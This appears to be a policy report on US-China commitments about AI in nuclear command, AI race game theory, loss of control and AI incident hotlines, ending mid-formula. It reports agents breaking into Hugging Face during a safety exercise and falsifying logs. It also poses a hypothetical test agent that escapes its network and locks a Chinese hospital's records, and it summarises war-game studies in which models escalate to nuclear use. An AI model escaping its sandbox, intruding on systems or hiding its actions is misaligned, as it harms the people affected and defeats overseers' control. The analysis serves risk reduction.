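1. **Warning.** Satellites look for the heat of rocket engines, and radars then track the missiles. AI could help to tell a real launch from a forest fire or a glint of sunlight.
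2. **Communication.** Networks carry warnings up to leaders and orders down to crews. AI could route messages around damaged links or spot an intruder.
3. **Planning.** Military staff prepare options, each with its own targets and weapons. AI could revise them within minutes as the situation changed.
4. **Decision.** A leader chooses an option or decides to wait. In the United States, the president alone can order a nuclear strike. AI could recommend a choice or, in the extreme case, make it.
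5. **Launch.** Crews check that the order is genuine and fire. AI could replace some of them.

An error early in the warning process can mislead the people who decide whether to launch. In September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported that five American missiles were on their way. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, reasoned that a real attack would involve far more than five and reported the warning as a false alarm. The system had probably misidentified sunlight on clouds as light from rocket engines.

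### The statement of November 2024

Presidents Biden and Xi met in Lima on 16 November 2024. The White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024) says both endorsed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden in Lima* (2024) says they stressed the same need, in the same words. Xinhua's shorter report, *Xi, Biden affirm need to enhance international AI cooperation* (2024), says explicitly that humans should have this control "instead of AI".

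Both accounts also mention constructive talks on AI, support for each other's UN resolutions on the subject and the aim of more international cooperation. Only the American account adds that the leaders stressed the need to develop military AI prudently and responsibly, and affirmed the need to address AI risks and improve safety. The nuclear sentence is therefore the only commitment on military AI that both governments put in writing.

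The accord covers the fourth step in the chain, and arguably the fifth. It doesn't mention warning, communication or planning. It also doesn't define control, so a president with two minutes to approve a program's recommendation would still formally control the decision. The Los Angeles Times later described it as keeping AI out of nuclear command and control altogether, which is much more than either government promised.

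### The understanding of November 2026

Treasury Secretary Bessent described a broader understanding after Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November 2026, but he gave different versions of it in a television interview reported by The Straits Times. He first said that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", then that SI should not be autonomous "for major military actions", and later that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

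These would be very different rules. The first rule would apply to a ship's missile defences, which may have to fire before a sailor can react. The others would exempt these defences, unless shooting down a missile counted as a major action. A person can also be involved in an operation without controlling it, for instance by switching on a system that then picks its own targets.

The two governments may have settled such questions in private, but VOA, the American government broadcaster, reported that no written statement released after the talks included the agreement. Xi's remark in Shenzhen that AI should remain under human control is consistent with Bessent's description but far less specific. For now, the main evidence for the understanding is one American official's account.

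### Russia and the United Nations

Any deal between Washington and Beijing leaves out Russia, which has one of the world's two largest nuclear arsenals. On 1 December 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), a resolution on AI in nuclear command. It demands human control and oversight of the entire command, control and communications system until nuclear weapons are eliminated. It also urges nuclear states to publish policies stating that AI will not initiate a decision to use nuclear weapons.

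The resolution first passed in committee by 115 votes to 8, with 44 abstentions. According to Reaching Critical Will's *First Committee Monitor, Vol. 23, No. 6*, the eight opponents were Argentina, Burundi, North Korea, France, Israel, Russia, Britain and the United States; China was not among them.

Countries could oppose the resolution and still want humans to control nuclear launches. France and Britain both voted against it, although its text notes their long-standing policy of keeping humans in control. The nuclear powers may have disliked its breadth or its link to disarmament. *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025) reports that the United States said it opposed a companion resolution on military AI in general because it feared a "global governance regime" with central control over the technology. The United States had voted for a similar text a year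 earlier.

Russia's position is less clear. The resolution cites declarations on human control by the other four nuclear powers that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises, but none by Russia. The United States and Russia have also resisted related rules. Their opposition helped to weaken a text on autonomous weapons in November 2026, according to CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

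That same month, Trump, Xi and Putin signed a joint declaration in Shenzhen. They promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks but set no date for it, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration* (Croucher, 2026) lists the subjects they agreed on, and AI isn't among them. The dialogue could still cover AI, and Russia would then have to directly address its role in launch decisions.

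India, which never joined the treaty, has been clearer. In October 2026 its delegate told the UN that humans should decide whether to use nuclear weapons, according to News India Times' *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls and Legal No-First-Use Pledges* (2026).

The wordings differ mainly in how much of the chain they cover.

| Commitment | What it covers | What humans must do |
|---|---|---|
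| Biden and Xi, 2024 | The decision to use nuclear weapons | Keep control |
| France and Britain | All actions critical to informing and carrying out the decision | Keep control and be involved |
| UN resolution, 2025 | The whole nuclear command, control and communications system | Keep control and oversight |
| Trump and Xi, 2026, as Bessent described it | Major military operations | Be involved |

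### Why this agreement was easier

The usual explanation for the 2024 statement is that neither side lost an advantage it wanted. A missile takes about half an hour to fly between the two countries. Letting a program order the response would save a few of those minutes but require a leader to give up the most important decision he could ever make. In 2022, the United States had already published its policy of keeping humans involved, so the statement required no change from it.

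The one serious reason to automate launch decisions is that a government may fear losing its leaders in a surprise attack and want a system that can retaliate without them. The Soviet Union built such a system, Perimeter, in the 1980s. Once switched on, it would have let officers in a deep bunker launch the remaining missiles if sensors detected nuclear explosions and contact with the leadership was lost. Soviet designers considered a fully automatic version but kept people in the system. Submarines that can survive the first attack reduce the need for a system like Perimeter.

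Even so, the agreement came after months of resistance, according to GZERO Media's *China says no to AI-powered nukes* (2024). Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, told the Los Angeles Times that Chinese officials naturally see any American proposal to limit a capability as a trap. Beijing may therefore have hesitated because the proposal was American, even though it had no wish to let AI launch its missiles.

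### Warning and advice

By contrast, every nuclear power wants the advantage of faster and more accurate warning. General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, said in October 2024 that AI would improve decision-making but must never make the decisions. VOA quotes Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, as saying that China's armed forces want to use AI to decide and act faster than their opponents.

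How much better warning helps depends on how likely an attack was in the first place. Let $a$ be the chance of an attack on a given day, $d$ the chance that the system detects a real one, and $f$ the chance of a false alarm on a day without one. When the alarm sounds, the chance that the attack is real is

$$\frac{d\,a}{d\,a+f(1-a)}.$$

Suppose the system detects 99 per cent of attacks, and AI makes false alarms ten times rarer. (These numbers are invented.)

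| Chance that an alarm is real | False alarm one day in 1,000 | False alarm one day in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Quiet day, attack chance one in a million | 0.1% | 1% |
| Severe crisis, attack chance one in 1,000 | 50% | 91% |

On a quiet day, 99 per cent of the better system's alarms would still be false. In a crisis it would usually be right, which is a benefit if it keeps a leader from acting on a false alarm. But officers who have seen a system fail only once in 27 years may stop questioning it. If they become more than ten times as likely to believe a false alarm, AI will have increased the danger. Developers also cannot train a warning system on real nuclear missile attacks, because there have never been any. The system has to learn from simulations and may fail in a crisis that differs from them.

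Using AI to advise commanders raises the same problem. Liao warns that commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations unless someone defines which decisions people must make. The UN resolution also mentions shorter response times, false outputs and the risk of intruders tampering with a system. An enemy who corrupted the data behind a recommendation could mislead a president without tampering with the launch system.

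Agreement is therefore easy on the launch decision itself, but not on much of what leads up to it. Washington and Beijing are unlikely to promise to keep AI out of warning systems, but they might agree on simpler rules, such as requiring two different kinds of sensor to confirm an attack before anyone recommends a response. The United States already looks for this kind of confirmation, and describing the principle would reveal little about the sensors.

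AI could also make nuclear war more likely without having any role in launch decisions. If it helped one country find the other's submarines, the second country could no longer count on them to survive a first strike and would have more reason to fire early. Neither the 2024 statement nor Bessent's version of the 2026 understanding addresses this risk.

### Language models in simulated crises

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) tested how language models behave when they play national leaders. Each simulation had eight fictional countries, all played by the same model, and began with an invasion, a cyberattack or no conflict. Over 14 simulated days, each country chose from 27 actions ranging from negotiation to a nuclear strike.

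All five models escalated unpredictably and tended to start arms races, though they rarely launched nuclear strikes. A version of GPT-4 without the usual safety training was the most violent, so training evidently made some difference. These models are now long out of date.

*AI Arms and Influence* (2026), a more recent study by Kenneth Payne, a strategy scholar at King's College London, used much stronger models. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear powers. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, and chose a public signal and an action that didn't have to match it. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the 21 games, but all-out nuclear attacks were much rarer. No model chose to give in, and threats provoked escalation more often than they produced concessions. GPT-5.2 was restrained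 in open-ended games but far more aggressive in those with a deadline.

The deadline result matters most for nuclear command, because a real warning would leave a leader very little time. An AI adviser that seems cautious in ordinary exercises might give quite different advice with only minutes left to decide.

These games are weak evidence of what a real system would do, though. A model may treat a fictional crisis as a story in which giving in would be dull, and 21 games between three models is a small sample. The two studies also differ too much in design to show whether newer models are more warlike. We would also need to know how people behave in the same game. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth and colleagues, 2024) compared models with 214 national security experts in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. The models broadly agreed with the experts but differed significantly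 in particular actions and strategies. These differences are a reason to test an AI adviser carefully before a crisis, but the results give little support to the view that models are always more dangerous than people.

### A promise nobody can check

Neither government can inspect the other's launch procedures, so China can't tell whether an American officer is weighing a recommendation or merely approving it.

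Such a promise may still help if the two governments are in an assurance game, in which each would rather keep humans in charge but would automate if it thought its rival was about to. If the game's four outcomes are worth 4, 3, 2 and 1 to each side, from best to worst, and $p$ is the chance that the rival keeps its promise, then keeping one's own is better when

$$4p+(1-p)\ge 3p+2(1-p),\quad\text{that is,}\quad p\ge\tfrac12.$$

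A statement that raised $p$ from 0.4 to 0.6 would change what a government did. But a government that planned to automate would also want its rival to keep humans in charge, so it would make the same promise, a difficulty the game theorist Robert Aumann pointed out in games like this one. The promise alone therefore shouldn't raise $p$ very much. If each side would keep humans in charge whatever the other did, which seems more likely today, the promise changes nothing now but may matter later if new weapons shorten the time for a decision.

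The two countries made a similar promise in 1998, when President Clinton and President Jiang Zemin agreed not to aim their strategic nuclear missiles at each other. Neither side could verify it, and crews can load new targets within minutes. The agreement improved relations but left both sides able to attack.

A public promise also lets an American or Chinese officer who objects to an automated system cite his own president, and a later leader who wanted such a system would have to explain the reversal. The 2024 statement has been useful abroad as well. The General Assembly quoted it a year later when urging other states to make similar declarations. These effects are modest, but the statement takes little effort to maintain. It needs no regular meetings, so neither government can suspend it by cancelling one.

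The unwritten understanding of 2026 has less of this value. An officer can't easily cite a sentence from a television interview, and each government can later give a different account of the terms. The understanding could also do harm if officials treated the problem as solved and gave less attention to warning and advice, where AI is more likely to be used.

Both governments could make their promises more informative without opening their command systems to inspection. They could publish the same text, specifying which steps require a person, how many people must agree, and what evidence they must see besides an AI system's recommendation. Either government could still describe its procedures falsely. But officials in both countries would have to work out what human control means in practice, and their own officers would know if the procedures didn't match the text.

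## Loss of control as a shared interest

A promise to keep people in charge of nuclear launches assumes that people can control the AI systems around them. If a very capable system escaped that control, it could threaten the country that built it as much as that country's rivals. Neither side would want this, so even hostile governments have a reason to cooperate to prevent it.

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* compares loss of control with two older dangers of arms races, being overtaken and provoking a war. A state that built superintelligence first might put itself above all other states, but if the system escaped its control, the system might take that position instead. (Superintelligence here has its research meaning, AI far more capable than people at almost everything, not the Trump administration's.)

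### When danger changes the game

Suppose two countries each choose whether to race towards superintelligence or hold back. Each values winning at 1, both holding back at 0.7, a win by the rival at 0.2 and catastrophe at 0. A country that races alone always wins, and if both race, they have equal chances of winning. The winner's system has a probability $r$ of escaping control and ruining both countries. These numbers are invented.

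Racing alone is worth $1-r$, where $r$ is the risk of losing control. At a 10 per cent risk it is worth 0.9, which is more than the 0.7 from both sides holding back. Once the risk passes 30 per cent, it is worth less than 0.7.

| Risk of catastrophe | One country's choice | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Hold back | 0.70 | 0.18 |
| 10% | Race | 0.90 | 0.54 |
| 40% | Hold back | 0.70 | 0.12 |
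| 40% | Race | 0.60 | 0.36 |

The countries are in a prisoner's dilemma if the chance of catastrophe is 10 per cent, and in an assurance game if it is 40 per cent. Even at 40 per cent, racing is still the best response to a rival that races, because a country that holds back alone faces the same chance of catastrophe from its rival's system and gives up its own chance of winning.

The danger therefore doesn't end the race by itself. If $p$ is the chance that the rival holds back, a country should hold back too when

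$$p \ge \frac{0.4(1-r)}{0.1+0.6r}.$$

At a 40 per cent risk of catastrophe, a government needs to be about 71 per cent sure that its rival will hold back before it does the same. At a 60 per cent risk, it needs to be only 35 per cent sure. How bad it considers losing doesn't affect the 30 per cent threshold, because a country that races alone doesn't lose, but it does affect how sure the government needs to be. If a rival's win is worth nothing to it, the 71 per cent rises to 75.

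Narrow cooperation has to be worthwhile while both sides are racing, as it is in this example. If shared precautions cut the risk from 40 to 20 per cent, each racer's expected result rises from 0.36 to 0.48. However, 20 per cent is below the threshold, so the precautions also turn the assurance game back into a prisoner's dilemma. Mutual restraint would still be better for both, at 0.7 each, but neither would now keep to it voluntarily.

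The threshold is as high as 30 per cent only because the example treats catastrophe as slightly worse than losing. If catastrophe is worth −2 instead of 0, the threshold drops to 10 per cent. *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, gives a general version. Count a world in which nobody builds superintelligence as zero, and let $W$ be the value of winning and $D$ the cost of catastrophe. The game changes when the probability of catastrophe reaches

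$$\frac{W}{W+D}.$$

If catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, a 10 per cent risk of catastrophe is enough to cancel the expected gain from racing. If it is 99 times as bad, a 1 per cent risk is enough.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) cites surveys of more than 2,700 AI researchers in which between 38 and 51 per cent saw at least a 10 per cent chance of disasters on the scale of human extinction or a permanent loss of control. Nobody has a reliable way to calculate such a probability. Even if two governments accepted the same estimate, they could have different incentives to race or cooperate because they value winning differently.

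It also matters how much cutting corners helps a country to win. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND model, allow a cautious country to beat a hasty one. Let $A$ be the value of arriving first, $B$ the value of arriving second, $x$ the cautious country's chance of winning, and $c$ the cost of the added danger, which both countries bear. Haste is the better choice against a cautious rival if

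$$(0.5-x)(A-B)>c.$$

With $A=1$ and $B=0.2$, the gain from haste is only 0.04 if the cautious country still wins 45 per cent of the time, and quite a small danger outweighs it. If caution cuts the country's chance of winning to 5 per cent, the gain from haste rises to 0.36. An official who thinks safety tests barely slow a company down can therefore favour restraint at a much lower level of risk than one who thinks the tests determine who wins the race.

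Abraham and colleagues also let the countries choose again in each round until someone succeeds. If careful development pays better in the meantime, perhaps because customers trust the products more, that income can sustain restraint while success is far off. As success in any given round becomes more likely, the prize matters more relative to that income. Restraint may therefore be hardest to sustain when the systems are becoming most dangerous.

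### The Manhattan Trap

Some Americans want a national project, modeled on the Manhattan Project, to build superintelligence before China does. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) accept two of the advocates' assumptions for the sake of argument: that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that states understand this and act rationally to survive. They then argue that if both were true, a race would be self-defeating.

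They argue that a decisive advantage would require the leader's system to improve extremely fast, because rivals would have time to catch up or intervene if AI improved gradually. That would leave very little time to work out how to control the system, and methods that worked on weaker systems might fail. The race would also draw people and money away from research on control. And a system that could defeat every foreign army could presumably defeat its owner's army too. The assumption that AI could give a decisive advantage makes winning the race so attractive, but it also implies that loss of control would be more likely and more harmful.

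They see two other dangers. A rival that expected to be at America's mercy might attack its data centres before the project was finished, or steal the results. Successful spying would eliminate the American lead, and an attack becomes more tempting if spying fails. The second danger is that a finished system would give whoever controlled it enormous power at home. This could make a coup in Washington much easier, even though the project was meant to protect democracy from China. Leaders in Beijing might have a similar worry about whoever ran a Chinese project.

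Katzke and Futerman conclude that the race is a trust dilemma, also called an assurance game. In their illustration, each side gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With these payoffs, a country should hold back if it sees better than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will do the same. They therefore think verification could work even if it were far from perfect.

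The earlier example required 71 per cent confidence at a 40 per cent risk, so the confidence required depends heavily on the payoffs. Katzke and Futerman chose their numbers to illustrate the game, not to estimate real values. Weak verification is enough only if even the winner of a race gains very little, and a government that believed this would need little persuading not to race.

A shared danger isn't always enough to make rivals hold back. Suppose the United States sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control of a superintelligence if it builds one, and a 20 per cent chance that China will build one if the United States holds back. If the United States considers Chinese domination as bad as extinction, it will build the system, because the 10 per cent risk is the smaller one. An agreement that cut the chance of a Chinese superintelligence to 5 per cent would reverse the decision.

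Katzke and Futerman think the two sides could verify such an agreement, because satellites would detect the enormous data centres that a superintelligence project needs. They also expect the project to be distinct enough from civilian AI that inspectors would learn few other secrets. This part of their case is weaker, because American companies are pursuing ever more general AI through the models they already sell, and an inspector might struggle to tell a forbidden project from the next commercial release. Katzke and Futerman consider a lack of political will a bigger obstacle than verification.

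### Why rivals might race anyway

One government that believes the risk is low can start a race that the other considers ruinous. If American officials put the risk of catastrophe at 40 per cent and Chinese officials put it at 10, then with the payoffs in the first example, China races whatever the United States does. The Americans would prefer mutual restraint, but they expect China to race, so they race too, because by their own estimate racing yields 0.36 and holding back only 0.12. The result is the same if the two countries' estimates are swapped. Abraham and colleagues assume that both countries see the same risks, and Roussel and colleagues leave differing beliefs for later work, so both models omit one of the main obstacles to restraint.

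Each side may also trust its own safety work more than its rival's. Suppose both governments think that their own system would carry a 10 per cent risk and their rival's a 40 per cent risk. Each then values racing alone at 0.9, mutual restraint at 0.7, a mutual race at 0.51, and holding back against a racer at 0.12. They are in a prisoner's dilemma, even though each believes that a victory for the other would be very dangerous. Frightening evidence about AI may not lead them to cooperate. A government that learns of new dangers may conclude that its own victory is even more important, because it believes it is the more careful of the two.

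Presidents and party leaders may also take risks that their countries shouldn't. Roussel and colleagues point out that an American administration faces an election every four years and may put short-term success ahead of the country's long-term interest. A reader of the LessWrong post suggested that an ageing leader might gamble on superintelligence in the hope that it would cure ageing in time to save him, since he would have much less to lose than a young citizen.

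Roussel and colleagues also examine what happens when one country is ahead. They assume that racing carries a 15 per cent risk, and they express the cost of catastrophe as a multiple of the value of winning safely. In their harshest setting, a loser gets nothing and both sides have a good idea of what it takes to win. For two equal rivals, their formulas then give these results:

- If catastrophe costs less than about 1.6 times what victory is worth, both race.
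- Between about 1.6 and 8.9 times, each pauses if it expects the other to.
- Above about 8.9 times, each pauses even if the other races.

The last result differs from that of the simpler game, in which racing is always the best response to a rival that races. In Roussel and colleagues' model, a country that pauses still has some chance of winning, and if it wins, its system is safe. Pausing can therefore prevent a catastrophe even when the rival doesn't cooperate.

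Now suppose the leader would win nine times out of ten if both countries behaved alike. It would pause, whatever its rival did, once catastrophe was about as bad as victory was good. The laggard would keep racing until catastrophe was about 3.7 times as bad as victory was good, because the leader's pause gives it a rare chance to overtake. Between those two thresholds, the leader pauses while the laggard races, which Roussel and colleagues call Subversion. American officials who oppose a pause usually fear something like this.

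*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* notes that the political scientist James Fearon doubts that even superintelligence could overcome the countermeasures that protect a nuclear deterrent, and that others expect spies to erode any lead. If they are right, winning the race would be less valuable and losing it less frightening, which would make restraint easier. But a country can't safely test whether they are right beforehand, and a leader who merely suspects that winning would be decisive may still race.

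Roussel and colleagues think fear of losing control is growing, which would bring a pause closer. Their evidence includes American opinion polls, open letters by scientists, the 2023 safety summit in Britain and an executive order President Biden signed that year. Most of this evidence comes from Western countries, and Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reported that in Shenzhen in November 2026 Trump called the technology "almost completely good", though with "some bad elements". That same month Alexandr Wang, now Meta's chief AI officer, wrote that it was hard to imagine people staying in control of a system a thousand times smarter than they are. Opinion is divided within the United States as well as between the United States and China.

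### Agents that entered other people's systems

In July 2026, nearly 700 autonomous agents built with OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. They did this during a safety exercise and tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs, according to Reuters reporting cited by VOA. Australia later said an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal.

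These incidents make the cross-border danger easier to take seriously, because the Australian breach reached another country's government without any hostile state behind it. But neither incident was the kind of catastrophe in the games above. The agents entered systems without permission, which falls far short of permanently escaping human control, and we can infer little from the incidents about how likely such an escape is.

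They also expose a gap in the shared-interest argument. A superintelligence that nobody could control would ruin its maker, but an agent that breaks into a foreign hospital mostly hurts the hospital. Its maker may face embarrassment, lawsuits and new regulation, but these are weaker reasons to be careful than survival. Rivals share an interest in preventing accidents of this size mainly because either could be the next victim.

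They also share an interest in not mistaking an accident for an attack. Xiao (2026), in *AI Safety Is Where U.S.-China Cooperation Still Matters*, warns that governments may find it harder to tell a malfunction from hostile intent as AI systems become more autonomous and opaque. Suppose an American AI agent accidentally gets into a Chinese power company's computers during a test and deletes the traces. The intrusion would look like espionage or preparation for sabotage to the Chinese engineers who find it. If the two countries are already in a crisis, Beijing may retaliate before anyone in Washington knows what happened.

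Both governments would want to avoid that even if they thought superintelligence was impossible. A warning through the planned incident channel could prevent it without either side having to accept the other's estimate of how likely a catastrophe is. Such incidents are therefore a firmer basis for narrow cooperation than the larger danger is, although cooperating on small accidents may do little to prevent a large one.

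### What Chinese officials and scientists say

Chinese officials haven't always treated loss of control as a real problem. At the first official talks on AI, in Geneva in 2024, the Chinese delegation dismissed American concerns about runaway AI as almost theoretical, the Los Angeles Times reported. Jake Sullivan thought the Chinese were less convinced than the Americans that AI would soon match people in all areas. They were more interested in using it in factories and services, so they saw loss of control as abstract.

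In September 2024, China's national committee for cybersecurity standards, TC260, published an AI safety framework that included the risk of AI copying itself and trying to seize control from people. A revised framework the following year made preventing loss of control one of its principles. The frameworks are guidance rather than law, but Chinese standards often shape what companies do and what regulators later require.

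In January 2026, President Xi warned the Politburo about losing control of future technologies, according to DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*. In a public speech in Shanghai that July, he made his first known reference to losing control of AI in particular. The word he used, *shikong*, is more specific than the "controllability" that Chinese policy had long demanded. Controllability can mean political control, cybersecurity or a preference for Chinese technology. DigiChina still found it unclear whether China's leaders worry about alignment in the sense that AI safety researchers do.

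Foreign minister Wang Yi said in October that China and the United States had a responsibility to keep AI under human control, according to Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-US joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026). A government could endorse that statement because it fears runaway AI, or because it wants to ensure that AI never undermines the Communist Party. The motive may not matter much for a joint rule that people must be able to shut a system down, but it probably matters for research on whether a system is secretly pursuing its own goals.

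Scientists have been much more explicit. The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) have brought together senior Chinese and Western researchers since 2023. *International Dialogues on AI Safety* lists Andrew Yao, a computer scientist at Tsinghua University in Beijing, and Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, among the signatories of the group's 2024 statements in Beijing and Venice. Both men have won the Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science.

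According to Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, the red lines proposed in the Beijing statement would prohibit systems that can copy or improve themselves autonomously, seek power or deceive their creators. The Venice group wanted developers to show domestic authorities that their systems would not cross such lines. Countries could then require compliance for access to their markets. IDAIS met again in Shanghai in July 2025 to discuss misaligned AI and call for international cooperation.

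Xiao, who works at Tsinghua, has observed that many Chinese and American experts share these concerns whatever their politics, and have discussed loss of control with each other in unofficial meetings. But most people who attend such meetings already worry about the danger. Their agreement shows that people of different nationalities can share a view of the risk, but it is much weaker evidence of what generals, ministers or company founders think.

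Scientists could narrow the disagreement over how large the risk is. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Singapore AI Safety Institute, 2026) lists assessing loss-of-control risk among its priorities. If both governments trusted the same methods, neither could so easily assume that its own systems were the safe ones. They would also have to agree on what evidence would change their minds, and each might resist a finding that it should slow down.

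American officials have reason to be wary of Chinese warnings, because a country that is behind gains if it can frighten the leader into slowing down. Daniel Remler, who took part in the Geneva talks for the State Department, doubts that China is ignorant of the risks of advanced AI or uninterested in building it. He told the Los Angeles Times that China is behind because its laboratories lack computing power, not because it has chosen to be. But *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* judges that China does not yet seem determined to race to superintelligence. The intentions of Chinese companies are harder to judge than this suggests. In 2025 Eddie Wu, the chief executive of Alibaba, announced a plan for reaching superintelligence, backed by more than $53 billion of investment.

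Beijing can make the opposite complaint. If American companies are trying hardest to build superintelligence, the Chinese may see loss of control as an American hazard that Americans should fix. Statements from either government are therefore weak evidence of how much that government fears the danger. A government would give better evidence by taking a precaution that put it at a disadvantage in the race, such as delaying one of its own country's leading models because tests suggested that people might not be able to control it.

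## Incident channels and safety work in parallel

Governments that distrust each other can still warn each other of accidents. Each can also make its own AI safer for its own reasons and exchange findings with the other. The United States and China have agreed to try both. Accident warnings are the older approach, which the United States and the Soviet Union used for decades.

### The hotline

During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, American officials took almost twelve hours to receive and decode one long message from the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev. The Soviet ambassador in Washington sent his reports home through Western Union, which collected them by bicycle messenger. In June 1963 the two governments agreed to set up a direct line between their capitals, and it opened that August.

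The Washington-Moscow hotline was a teleprinter link, though people remember it as a red telephone. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that some have compared the planned AI channel to a red telephone. Each side typed hotline messages in its own language and left the translation to the other, which gave leaders time to think and avoided the mistakes of a hurried interpreter. Operators exchanged test messages around the clock to find faults before a crisis. They encrypted the traffic with tapes of random characters, each used only once. Cryptographers already knew this method, so neither side had to reveal its own codes.

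The hotline made messages between Washington and Moscow faster and clearer in June 1967, during the war between Israel and its Arab neighbours. Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, the *Liberty*, in what Israel said was a mistake. President Johnson sent aircraft from a carrier in the Mediterranean and used the hotline to tell the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, that the planes were only going to investigate. Soviet commanders nearby might otherwise have thought that America was joining the war. Two days later, Kosygin used the same line to threaten military action if Israel didn't stop its advance.

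### Incidents at sea

While a hotline helps once something has gone wrong, the Incidents at Sea Agreement was meant to make incidents rarer. The leaders of the American and Soviet navies signed it in Moscow in May 1972, after years in which their warships had shadowed each other at close range. In May 1967, the American destroyer *Walker* collided with Soviet warships on two successive days in the Sea of Japan.

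Under the agreement, captains had to stay out of each other's formations and signal what they were about to do. They could not simulate attacks by aiming guns or missiles at the other side's ships, and pilots could not make mock attacks. Each government warned mariners, normally three to five days ahead, of anything that might endanger them. After an incident, the two sides exchanged information through naval attachés. Officers met every year to review recent incidents.

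Neither navy gave up any ships or patrols. The meetings continued after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, probably because they were dull, professional and useful to both navies, whose sailors were the ones at risk. The agreement was weaker against deliberate provocation. In 1988 Soviet ships bumped two American warships in the Black Sea. Moscow claimed the Americans were in Soviet waters, and the agreement covered only the high seas.

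The planned AI channel resembles the hotline more than the naval agreement. An equivalent of the naval rules would govern how companies test agents. For instance, developers might have to keep tests away from real foreign networks and give each test agent an identifier that a foreign engineer could look up. A spy could forge the identifier, so it would mainly help engineers sort out honest mistakes. Engineers from both countries could also meet once a year to review what had gone wrong, without anyone having to give up a model.

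### What an AI channel needs

Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both governments would first need to require major AI companies to report serious incidents domestically, then agree on a threshold for notifying each other. He also expected the channel to need its own technical staff, and thought its durability would depend on how well it protected sensitive information.

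Reporting comes first because a government can't pass on a warning it never received. China's AI regulations already included some reporting duties by early 2025. In the United States, California's 2025 law on frontier AI gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's emergency office. If death or serious injury is imminent, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority. Those deadlines may suit a regulator, but they are much too long for a government that has to explain itself to a nuclear-armed rival before that rival retaliates.

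The threshold for notifying the other side is harder to set. Triolo suggests that an agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country would be a likely trigger. Kyle Chan expects the two sides to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm. Triolo's trigger could bring a warning in time to prevent harm, but it might also produce so many notices that officials stopped reading them. Notices under Chan's threshold would be rare enough to get attention but would often arrive too late to prevent the harm.

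The two governments could use both technical and ministerial channels, with technical staff telling each other about break-ins directly and ministers hearing only about serious harm. Melanie Sisson of Brookings adds that news of an incident affecting nuclear command or similarly critical systems should reach both leaders quickly. She also distinguishes accidents and unexpected behaviour during AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI. A government has good reason to report its own country's accidents but won't report an attack it ordered.

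Staff running an incident channel would need to be able to understand a computer log at any hour and have the authority to send a message without waiting for a minister. Triolo suggests housing them in the existing safety institutes or in new regulatory bodies. The authority to answer messages is just as important. After an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart, although the two militaries had had a direct telephone link for years.

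Companies, like governments, worry about revealing secrets. A full incident report might reveal an unreleased model, the instructions in a test and the security hole through which an AI agent escaped. If the rival government could also use the report as grounds for sanctions, a company would have reason to report as little as possible. The two sides could agree to pass on only what the recipient needs to stop the harm, and not to treat a notice as an admission of fault. American and Soviet space engineers worked roughly this way.

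### An agent shuts down a hospital

Suppose an American company is testing whether an agent can find flaws in a copy of some hospital software. The agent escapes from the test network, finds a real hospital in Chengdu running the same software, and locks its patient records. With a working channel, the next few hours might go like this:

1. The hospital cancels operations and sends ambulances elsewhere. Its engineers trace the commands to rented servers in Virginia.
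2. Within an hour, the hospital reports the attack. (China's rules on cybersecurity incidents set that deadline for operators of critical infrastructure.) Officials in Beijing now know that something in America has disabled a Chinese hospital.
3. In the third hour, the American company notices that the agent has left the test network. It stops the agent and calls the government's incident desk.
4. The desk's engineers check the company's logs. A hospital out of action is clearly serious harm, so they can send a notice at once.
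5. In the fifth hour, Beijing receives the message. It gives the time of entry, the accounts the agent used, the files it changed, the key that unlocks the records and the telephone number of an engineer. It leaves out which model the agent ran on, how the company trained it and how it escaped.
6. The Chinese desk confirms that the details match, the hospital restores its records, and the two desks check whether the agent reached any other hospitals.

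Beijing knew about the attack four hours before it got an explanation. The channel therefore has to carry questions as well as warnings, so that Chinese officials can ask in the first hour whether the Americans recognise the intrusion. Even the answer "we're checking" might persuade Chinese officials to wait.

They also have to decide whether to believe the notice. Let $q$ be the chance they give to an accident before any message arrives. Let $\alpha$ be the chance that Washington sends a notice after an accident, and $\beta$ the chance that it sends a false one to cover up a deliberate attack. Once a notice arrives, the chance that the incident was an accident is

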